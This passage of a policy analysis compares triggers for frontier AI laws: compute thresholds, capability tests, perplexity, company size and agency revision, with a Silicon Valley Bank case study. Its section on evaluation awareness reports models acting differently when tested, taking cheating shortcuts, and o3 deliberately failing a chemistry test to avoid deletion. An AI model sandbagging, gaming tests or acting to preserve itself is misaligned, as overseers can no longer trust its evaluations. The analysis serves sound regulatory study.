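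This works better for a finished model than for a planned one. Erben and colleagues want developers to give notice shortly before the main training run, when there is no model to evaluate. They suggest a developer could compare its planned design with existing models, but this would give the Commission much less evidence than test results would.

Rebuttal also does not address dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission can designate these models separately, using criteria such as the quality of their training data and their number of users, but officials then have no presumption to rely on and must find the evidence themselves.

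### Protection for smaller models

Yo Shavit, an AI policy researcher, defended compute thresholds in 2026, arguing that they protect smaller models from regulation. They do this largely by letting developers know in advance whether the rules apply. A start-up planning a training run of 10^24 operations can tell, without a safety evaluation, that it is well below the European threshold for systemic risk and the American one for frontier models. If the law depended on dangerous capabilities alone, someone would have to test the start-up's model to find out whether the law applied. Transformer estimates that this would require thousands of evaluations of models that predictably pose no risk.

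Large runs are also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips in 2024 cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A company that can fund the larger run can probably also afford to write a transparency report.

Sacks's complaint that the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill would burden smaller developers is compatible with Shavit's claim, because the number of developers a threshold exempts depends on where it is set. A well-funded start-up can afford a $7 million training run, and the same run becomes cheaper every year as chips improve, so a fixed threshold exempts fewer companies over time. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, addressed this by also requiring that the training compute had cost more than $100 million. SB 53's revenue test has a similar effect, but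 only for the heavier duties.

McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between 10^25 and 10^26. That would weaken the suspicion that Anthropic favours the threshold as a barrier to competitors, but he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures.

Shavit's argument has a drawback that no choice of threshold removes. Any threshold that exempts harmless small models also exempts dangerous ones, so the protection depends on how closely compute tracks capability.

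### What its defenders have revised

Heim's position has changed in several ways. In 2024 he and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. Later phases usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in all but one of the cases they knew of. Erben and colleagues instead recommend counting, by default, all computation that contributes directly to the final model's parameters. They cite R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used about 20% of its training compute after pre-training.

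AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to work out each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A count of training compute that included only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Language models now learn partly from their own attempts at problems, which raises the same question of whether to count the computation used to produce those attempts.

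The 2025 study also says that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. It would use compute only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. It recommends raising the European threshold to 10^26 for this purpose, because the current one would cover too many older models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), partly written at GovAI, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the current European threshold by the end of 2028.

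LawAI's emphasis has moved towards combining measures. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the comments on California's draft report quoted in the previous section, LawAI staff members Arnold and Bernardo (2025) give their own views. They still prefer compute to tests based on the developer "at present", but want capability evaluations alongside it. They also suggest exempting models that have fallen out of use or have caused no trouble after months on the market.

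The experts who responded to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that governments need several types of threshold for different purposes, but they disagreed about what role training compute should play.

### The condition attached to the number

All these defences depend on someone revising the threshold. LawAI's article recommends writing an updating mechanism into the law, and Heim and Koessler want regulators to review the figure at least every couple of months. Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy" and warned in April 2025 that California would probably leave it out unless someone championed it. Two months later, Bommasani and colleagues went further, advising legislators to allow for replacing the metric itself if necessary. SB 53 provides only for yearly recommendations.

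Defenders of compute thresholds disagree on whether to raise or lower them. Erben and colleagues would raise Europe's threshold to the American level. Anthropic supported 10^26 in SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed that American legislators lower their threshold to the European level. McCandlish argues that the higher threshold excludes capable models and left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

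The two proposals serve different aims. A regulator that wants to keep watch on the ten or twenty most advanced models has to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Covering every model with a given dangerous ability instead requires lowering the threshold as developers learn to reach that ability with less compute. Even an agency with full power to revise the threshold would need the legislature to tell it which aim to pursue.

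## The view that the trigger should be what a model can do

The laws count training compute only as a stand-in for capability, and some critics would rather have them measure capability directly. The Center for Data Innovation objects that, under a compute threshold, two models with identical abilities can face different rules. Besides distillation, it names quantization (storing a model's parameters with less numerical precision) and pruning (removing parameters that matter little) as ways to make a smaller model that keeps much of a larger one's behaviour. A capability trigger would treat both models alike. It would also cover a developer that had found a more efficient way to train, as Anthropic may have done with the recent Claude models that stayed below 10^26 operations.

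A capability trigger would also leave out a very large model that turned out to be mediocre, so in principle it can reduce over-inclusion as well as under-inclusion. But capability has no natural unit, so someone has to decide which abilities to test, how to test them and what result is high enough to require reporting.

### How a law could define capability

The most direct design is to list particular dangerous abilities and test for each one. Leading developers already do this under their own safety frameworks and publish the results in a system card, a document released with a new model. The card for Anthropic's latest models, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covers subjects including biological threats, autonomy and cyberattacks. A framework usually sets a level of ability for each danger. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, rates a model "High" in biology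 if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A statute could adopt such levels and require a report from any developer whose model reached one.

These tests often give no clear answer. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level that called for them, though it had not confirmed this. A law could similarly require a report unless the developer can show that its model is below a set level. Developers would then have to report models whose test results were unclear, which is easier to justify than banning those models.

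A second design compares each model with the best ones in existence. The definition of high-impact capabilities discussed earlier, in Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act, works this way. But capability is only part of the evidence the Commission considers when it decides whether to designate a model individually. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include test results and the model's level of autonomy, but also its parameters, training data, training compute and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

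A relative definition covers the leading models at any given time, so it needs no amendment when they improve. But it covers them whether or not they are dangerous. If one of today's best models can help a novice make a biological weapon, an equally capable model released in 2029 will be able to do so too, but by then it may be too far behind the frontier to be covered.

The third design puts all models on one general scale. Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines the results of many tests into a single score. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says it rests on item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each test is at the same time. In its simplest form:

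expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A model two units above that difficulty should score 88%, and one four units above it should score 98%. Beyond that, strong models' scores hardly differ. But because every test uses the same scale, Epoch AI can add harder tests and still compare new models with older ones. It can also score a model that has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic uses its own version of the index in its safety evaluations.

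A single capability score would suit a statute, but it is an average, so a model with unremarkable general abilities and exceptional skill in virology could stay below the legal threshold. Such a score is better for identifying the most capable models than for identifying those that pose a particular danger.

In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation proposed that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards body in the US Commerce Department, to develop a "dynamic definition" of a frontier model in consultation with the private sector. CAISI would base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address, and would update it regularly as the technology advances. Maldonado, who wrote the proposal, expects the legal definitions to diverge further without a common one.

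The proposal also aims to keep the category relatively small, which could conflict with basing it on risk. If 200 models become able to plan a serious cyberattack, a definition based on that ability will cover them all, and the category can stay small only by leaving most of them out. Congress would have to tell CAISI which aim takes priority.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure of general capability that does not depend on exam-style tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A language model reads one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

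log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, which means that on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Developers measure perplexity after pre-training and before any reinforcement learning, and they also call log-perplexity pre-training loss.

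On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He describes modern AI as largely a matter of harnessing one process, the training of a predictor on a very large body of data. OpenAI published its perplexity scores for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

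Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, like that of the better model in the example. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the key passage of his post at length. In it, Pachocki suggests that developers commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not pass a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

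OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

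OpenAI was proposing a limit on development, but a legislature could use the same number to trigger a report. Perplexity would have one clear advantage over compute as a trigger, because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train a model, even if compute does not rise. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to compute for this reason. There is also some evidence that unexpected abilities can appear at low loss. Du (2024) defined emergent abilities by the loss at which they appear, and concluded that researchers cannot predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss.

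### What perplexity leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and accepted that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He also named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The measurement does not register reinforcement learning at all, because it comes before that stage. Kaplan compared OpenAI models by their loss and by their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The scores below come from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, and the losses from a self-published commentary, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*

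| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A trigger set at a loss of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The pattern also appears at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz sees little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A reporting rule that relied on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between them, so this drawback is as serious for reporting as for limits.

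The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable.

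Subtler tampering would be harder to spot. If a model gave one token in every thousand a probability of one in a billion, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.02 (20.7 / 1,000). That is nearly a year's progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors with access to the training data and code would probably notice the worst cases. They are less sure about changes with an innocent explanation, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its model's score on a particular dataset.

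How much developers game the trigger will depend on what they gain by it. A company might save months by disguising a model that a limit would otherwise delay. Avoiding a report that costs $500,000, the invented figure used earlier, would hardly justify tampering with a training run or the legal risk of being caught. But a developer that badly wanted to keep a model secret might still be tempted.

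Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies that could not improve pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic, which has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better methods while a limit held, and could advance very quickly once someone lifted or broke it. Both objections apply only if a rule is burdensome enough to change how companies train their models. They are therefore weak objections to a reporting duty, which, unlike a limit, leaves developers free to use any method.

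However, a reporting rule based on perplexity per token would be hard to apply across developers, because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage, so that the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 90 for each. If one developer's system splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 150, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.60. Only the second model appears to have passed Pachocki's window, although both predict the text equally well.

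Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that this would not be hard. All developers would also have to use the same test text, so OpenAI's private code would not work. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily.

Even with these fixes, perplexity would cover only the first stage of training. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability after training brings back the problems of testing a finished model.

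### Learning what a model can do in time

A developer can calculate training compute in advance, but it learns what a model can do only by testing it. This would make a ban on training dangerous models almost unworkable, because nobody could tell whether a training run was legal until most of it was over.

Whether a capability trigger works for reporting depends largely on when the report is due. It can work for California's transparency report, which is due when a developer releases a model, because the developer has normally tested the model by then. It comes too late for notice of a planned training run, and it may come too late to protect the weights or to inform the state about early internal use. Testing partly trained versions reduces the delay. The EU AI Act also helps, because its two-week period for notifying the Commission can begin when a developer learns that its model *will*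 meet the test for high-impact capabilities.

A model's measured ability can also rise after release, when someone gives it better tools or more time to reason. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test's standard setup and 95% on a setup adapted to that model. A law that applied to models scoring 80% or higher would cover this one if it were tested on the adapted setup, but not on the standard one. The standard setup makes for fairer comparisons between companies, but the higher score is a better measure of danger, because an attacker can adapt the setup too.

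A reporting law could require a new report whenever later tests show that a model has crossed the capability threshold. A ban has no equivalent remedy once the developer has let the public download the model's weights.

### Tests that wear out

A test stops being useful for comparing models once the best of them score close to the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting results.

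Once every leading model scores close to the maximum on a test, a trigger based on relative performance can no longer rank them. A fixed passing score still works in a limited way, since a model that passes has at least that much ability. But if the test was a rough proxy for a more dangerous ability, such as giving practical help with a weapon, a pass no longer shows whether the model has that ability or is merely good at the test.

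The case for "report unless you can rule it out" becomes stronger once a test is too easy for current models. Under a reporting rule, regulators can respond by asking for more information, whereas a ban on the same basis would keep products off the market because evaluators lacked harder questions. Good replacements may be slow to arrive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Legislators should at least avoid naming a test in a statute, because replacing the test would then require another statute.

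### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. The IAPS policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* cites a finding by the evaluator Apollo Research that these models can reliably distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real-world use.

Awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour, though it does not by itself spoil a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this changed the model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34%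 of attempts in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding a line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

These findings mostly concern how a model tends to behave, which matters for judging its safety. A capability trigger depends on what a model can do when it tries, so the more relevant danger is deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. IAPS describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the model o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test.

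High scores are therefore more trustworthy than low ones, because a model can fail a test on purpose but cannot easily fake the solution to a hard problem it has never seen. A licensing system that approves models with low scores would be badly exposed, since a sandbagging model would gain official permission. Such a model would also escape a reporting rule, but a reporting rule is easier to protect. Testers can train the model further on the task to bring out hidden ability. Legislators can also set the reporting score well below the level they fear. If a model could hide 10 points on an index and danger began at 150, they could require reports from 140 upwards. This would lead to some needless reports, whereas a ban with the same margin would block harmless models.

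### Who runs the tests

Developers carry out most of these tests themselves, and outsiders usually take part by invitation. Apollo Research (2026) notes that several companies have voluntarily given outside evaluators access to models before release. Even evaluators with generous access may not be able to publish all their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

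A serious weakness of a capability trigger is that the developer would produce the evidence that decides whether the law applies to it. The developer could choose easy tests, make little effort to bring out the model's full ability, or not test at all. A compute threshold is harder to manipulate this way because an inspector can check a count of operations against a cloud company's records.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments test the most advanced models themselves and that the law require these tests before release. It would also authorize governments in advance to apply graduated measures, from demands for information and further testing to, where necessary, restrictions on computing power. A government could then demand information on weaker evidence and hold back the harsher measures until its own tests confirmed a danger. But mandatory testing before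 release goes well beyond reporting, and an agency with a small staff could test only a few models.

A lighter reporting law could leave the testing to developers, require them to disclose their methods and all relevant results, and let an agency repeat a sample of the tests. The law would still have to determine who must test. A duty that begins only when a test shows a dangerous ability has no effect on a company that never runs the test, and requiring tests of every model would mean thousands of pointless evaluations. The law therefore needs a simpler trigger for testing, which could be training compute, as Heim and Koessler propose, or the size of the company.

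## The view that rules should attach to the company instead of the model

A company's size is easier to establish than a model's abilities, and a regulator can check it before the company has trained or tested anything. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that frontier AI laws apply to large developers as organisations. The law would cover a company once it passed a threshold, such as a set amount of yearly spending on AI research. It could then deal with how the company trains, tests, stores and uses all its models. Dean Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

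### Why the company

The paper accepts that legislators have to use some proxy for risk, but argues that technical features of models are an unstable proxy. Its main example is o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Many people had expected a much larger successor to GPT-4, but OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead. A small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly used far fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A compute threshold at that level would have missed o1-mini, while a company-based trigger that already covered OpenAI would have needed no amendment.

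A law based on individual models also has to assign every operation to one of them. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved version, should the repeated work count twice? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses that design to train a smaller model, should the law cover the smaller model too? Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer such questions, but that states might answer them differently.

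The same difficulty arises when a law requires a report on each "new" model, because developers constantly modify and combine existing ones. The authors suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and separately on major decisions it makes between those reports.

Under a company-based trigger, a developer can't escape the law by skipping a test, as it could under a capability trigger. But it could still skip a test to avoid having to disclose the result, so the law would also need to require testing.

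Some risks come from company practices more than from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from a foreign government, or quietly abolish an internal safety body. It might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, and the danger would depend partly on the company's staff and other software. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with it. Separate reports on the two could omit the risk of using them together.

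One argument for this view is that AI resembles banking, where a failure in a company's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs are different, because a manufacturer's later conduct rarely makes a pill it has already shipped more dangerous. The comparison with banking fits models that developers run on their own computers and keep changing. A model that anyone can download is more like a drug, since its developer has little control over it after release.

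### Revenue, research spending and computing power

Legislators could measure a company by its revenue, its research spending or its computing power. The table applies these measures to two invented companies. One is a laboratory that has $20 million in annual revenue, spends $2 billion of its investors' money a year on frontier research and rents its chips. The other is a retailer that has $50 billion in revenue and large data centres, spends $200 million a year on AI and trains only small models.

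| Trigger | Laboratory with little revenue | Retailer with small models |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Misses it | Covers it |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Covers it | Misses it |
| Large amount of computing power owned | Misses it | Covers it |
| SB 53 (compute and revenue) | Imposes only the lighter duties, once it begins training a frontier model | Misses it |

Revenue is the easiest measure to check, because companies already keep accounts of it. It indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but is a poor guide to what its models can do. A revenue threshold can also take effect late. SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, so a frontier developer that first passed $500 million during 2027 would not take on the heavier duties until 2028.

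Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute uses research spending, covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the delay in SB 53. This measure gives the most sensible result for both invented companies, but it leaves more room for dispute over what counts. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips that will last five years and spends little else. It passes the threshold if it counts the whole price at once, but not if it spreads the cost at $600 million a year.

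*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards that would limit this kind of gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risk. If safety testing counted towards the total, for example, a company just above the threshold could escape the law by testing less.

Counting the chips a company owns would miss laboratories that rent them, and would cover cloud companies for their customers' work. A better measure would count all the computation a company uses to develop AI in a year, whether on its own chips or rented ones. The cluster of 16,384 chips described earlier could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough for one model at twice the American threshold or twenty models of 10^25 operations each. A company-wide total would treat the two cases alike, whereas the American threshold covers only the single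 large model. The total would also include failed runs and computation used to generate training data. But a threshold fixed at a number of operations would still become outdated as chips got cheaper, and an inspector would have to separate the computation used for development from that used to serve customers.

### The bank-size threshold

American banking law has long set rules by company size. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These included stress tests and rules on capital and liquidity (ready access to cash). In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, but let the Fed apply them to banks with at least $100 billion. The Fed's 2019 "tailoring" rule sorted large banks into four categories, with the lightest standards for Category IV.

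Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, a day after the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion. Requests for another $100 billion were pending the next day, when California's regulator closed the bank.

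The bank's parent company had about $212 billion in assets when it failed, between the old and new thresholds. The stricter standards still applied to it, because it had entered Category IV after passing $100 billion in June 2021. But the changes had postponed closer supervision by at least three years, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review. Long transition periods delayed other requirements further. The bank's first Fed-run stress test was due in 2024, instead of 2020 under the old rules.

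The Federal Reserve calculates that under the old rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about $8 billion short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and $14 billion short in February 2023. The old $50 billion threshold alone would not have imposed that liquidity requirement. The requirement applied in full to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and Silicon Valley Bank met only the second condition. A test of the bank's activities, in this case its foreign exposure, would therefore have caught a weakness that a test of its size alone would have missed.

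Another $14 billion could not have covered withdrawals of more than $140 billion. The Fed argues that the stricter rules might have led the bank to hold more capital and cash, or encouraged earlier scrutiny of its finances.

### What the inquiries concluded

The Fed's 2023 review blamed poor management at the bank and supervisors who underestimated its weaknesses and were slow to make it fix the problems they did find. It also blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018, but cautioned that these causes are hard to separate on the basis of one failure. *Bank Regulation*, a review by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, similarly found risky strategies, weak risk management, and regulators who raised concerns but did too little about them.

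The inspector general found that after the 2018 change, examiners were expected to supervise larger and smaller banks below $100 billion in assets in much the same way. One Fed official said that banks with $10 billion and $95 billion were treated alike. Supervisors spent 7,919 hours on Silicon Valley Bank in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, although its assets grew from almost $70 billion to more than $100 billion. Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) interprets the inspector general as blaming the change only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

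A review the Fed commissioned from the consulting firm Starling goes further in clearing the change of blame. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced its initial findings in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) quotes her as saying that the delays "were not caused by the regulatory tailoring mandate". The review blames a culture of risk aversion and says staff knew, or should have known, about the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022. The Fed has not released the full report, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to rewrite history to justify deregulation. The preliminary findings assess the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026).

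These conclusions conflict less than they appear to. By March 2022 the bank had passed $100 billion and had a team of large-bank supervisors, so the higher threshold no longer exempted it from closer supervision. The inspector general's criticism is about the years before that. The disagreement is over whether the political pressure to reduce burdens on banks also made supervisors hesitate in 2022, as staff told the Fed's 2023 review.

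The case is evidence that raising a size threshold can delay scrutiny of a fast-growing company. It does not show that $50 billion was the right threshold, or that size is a good measure of danger. About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, which made a run much more likely, and another bank of the same size might have had far safer funding. The bank also doubled its assets twice in five years, which shows that companies do not always change slowly.

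The bank's final year is another warning for AI reporting laws. The bank had been sending the Fed monthly liquidity reports since January 2022, so supervisors had much of the information they needed, but they still failed to act in time.

### Money thresholds also go out of date

Inflation and economic growth push more companies above a fixed monetary threshold. In a statement published on 19 March (Federal Reserve, 2026), Fed governor Christopher Waller supported tying bank-size thresholds to nominal GDP, the size of the economy before adjusting for inflation. He noted that the world's largest bank in 1930 had $6 billion. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* estimates how far the Fed's thresholds had fallen behind. If that 42% gap has built up since the 2019 rule, nominal GDP has grown by about 6% a year, a rate that would double it in roughly 12 years.

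Regulators can correct this kind of drift by tying thresholds to a published statistic. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, a rule from the agency that insures American bank deposits, updates several amounts for inflation and provides for future adjustments. California's $500 million threshold has no automatic adjustment, only the yearly recommendations described earlier.

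Indexing the trigger to GDP would not be enough if AI spending grew much faster than the economy. Suppose the leading developers each spend $4 billion a year when a $1 billion trigger takes effect, and every developer's spending then doubles every two years. After four years, the leaders spend $16 billion each, and companies that once spent $250 million have reached the trigger. The trigger at first covered only companies that spent at least a quarter as much as the leaders, but it now covers companies that spend a sixteenth as much. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators would have to revise a company-based trigger, but predict that they would need to do so much less often than with a model-based one.

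### Capable models from smaller companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that the rules would miss companies they should cover than that companies would evade them. A developer might split its spending among several subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the small number of frontier developers would make such schemes obvious.

They have no comparable answer if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of smaller companies had such models, a separate company-based rule might cover those companies. Otherwise, they mainly recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient. They argue that the largest developers would still create distinctive risks, such as highly capable models that deceive their developers during training, and that governments would need to learn about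 these risks.

That reply justifies applying rules to large companies, but not relying on company size alone. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at $70 million. At that price, a company could have paid for fourteen such runs in a year and stayed below a $1 billion spending trigger, provided its other research costs were small. Replacing the American compute threshold with that trigger could therefore exempt some developers that the state laws now cover. A $100 million trigger would cover more of them, but also the smaller companies that David Sacks wants to protect.

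### Why current laws use both tests

Legislators combine company and model tests because each can exclude companies that the other would cover needlessly. The compute threshold keeps the hypothetical retailer out of SB 53, and the revenue test exempts a start-up with one large model from the heavier duties. A July 2025 California Assembly analysis describes an amendment that added a $100 million revenue test to the compute test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September, the figure was $500 million, according to another Assembly analysis.

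A law that applies only to companies that meet both tests will cover fewer companies it shouldn't, but it will also miss more that it should cover. SB 53 reduces this problem by applying its lighter duties to every frontier developer, which would include the hypothetical laboratory once it met the compute test. But the laboratory would not have to send the state summaries of risks from internal use, even though a company with few customers may do most of its riskiest work internally.

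Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a model-based trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. The state laws only partly follow this approach, because even their heavier duties mostly concern frontier models. A large developer could run hundreds of smaller models together internally without having to assess their combined risk. Legislators could close that gap by extending the internal-use reports to all of a large frontier developer's models, without changing either threshold.

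## The view that an agency should have power to revise the rule

All the triggers discussed so far can go out of date. A compute threshold misses gains from better training methods, tests become too easy, and a fixed sum of money covers more companies as spending grows. Some lawyers conclude that legislators should worry less about finding the right trigger than about who may change it and how fast. Arnold and Bernardo warn that a law that is hard to update may soon stop covering the systems its drafters had in mind.

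The speed of revision could matter more than the choice of trigger. Suppose, using invented rates, that a crude trigger becomes inaccurate by a factor of 3 each year and a better one by a factor of 1.5. If an agency resets the crude trigger every year, its error never exceeds a factor of 3. If only the legislature can reset the better trigger, and does so every six years, its error grows to a factor of 1.5^6, or about 11.

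This reasoning covers only errors that the agency has the power to correct. An agency that can change only a number cannot fix a law that measures the wrong thing. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a regulator could easily keep a model-based trigger up to date, which is one reason they prefer to regulate companies. Much depends on how the legislature grants the power, and on what happens to the rule if the power goes unused.

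### Rulemaking within limits

When a legislature shares this work with an agency, it usually sets the purpose and limits of a rule and lets the agency fill in the details. An American federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, responds to the important ones and issues a final version with its reasons. Companies can then challenge the rule in court. The procedure can take a year or more, but the agency does not need to win a vote in two chambers.

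LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recommends considering two definitions of the same term, a broad one in the statute and a more technical one in a regulation. Agencies can change regulations more easily than legislatures can amend statutes, and they often have more technical expertise. But statutes have more democratic legitimacy and are harder to challenge in court. The agency's definition can clarify the statutory one but generally can't override it.

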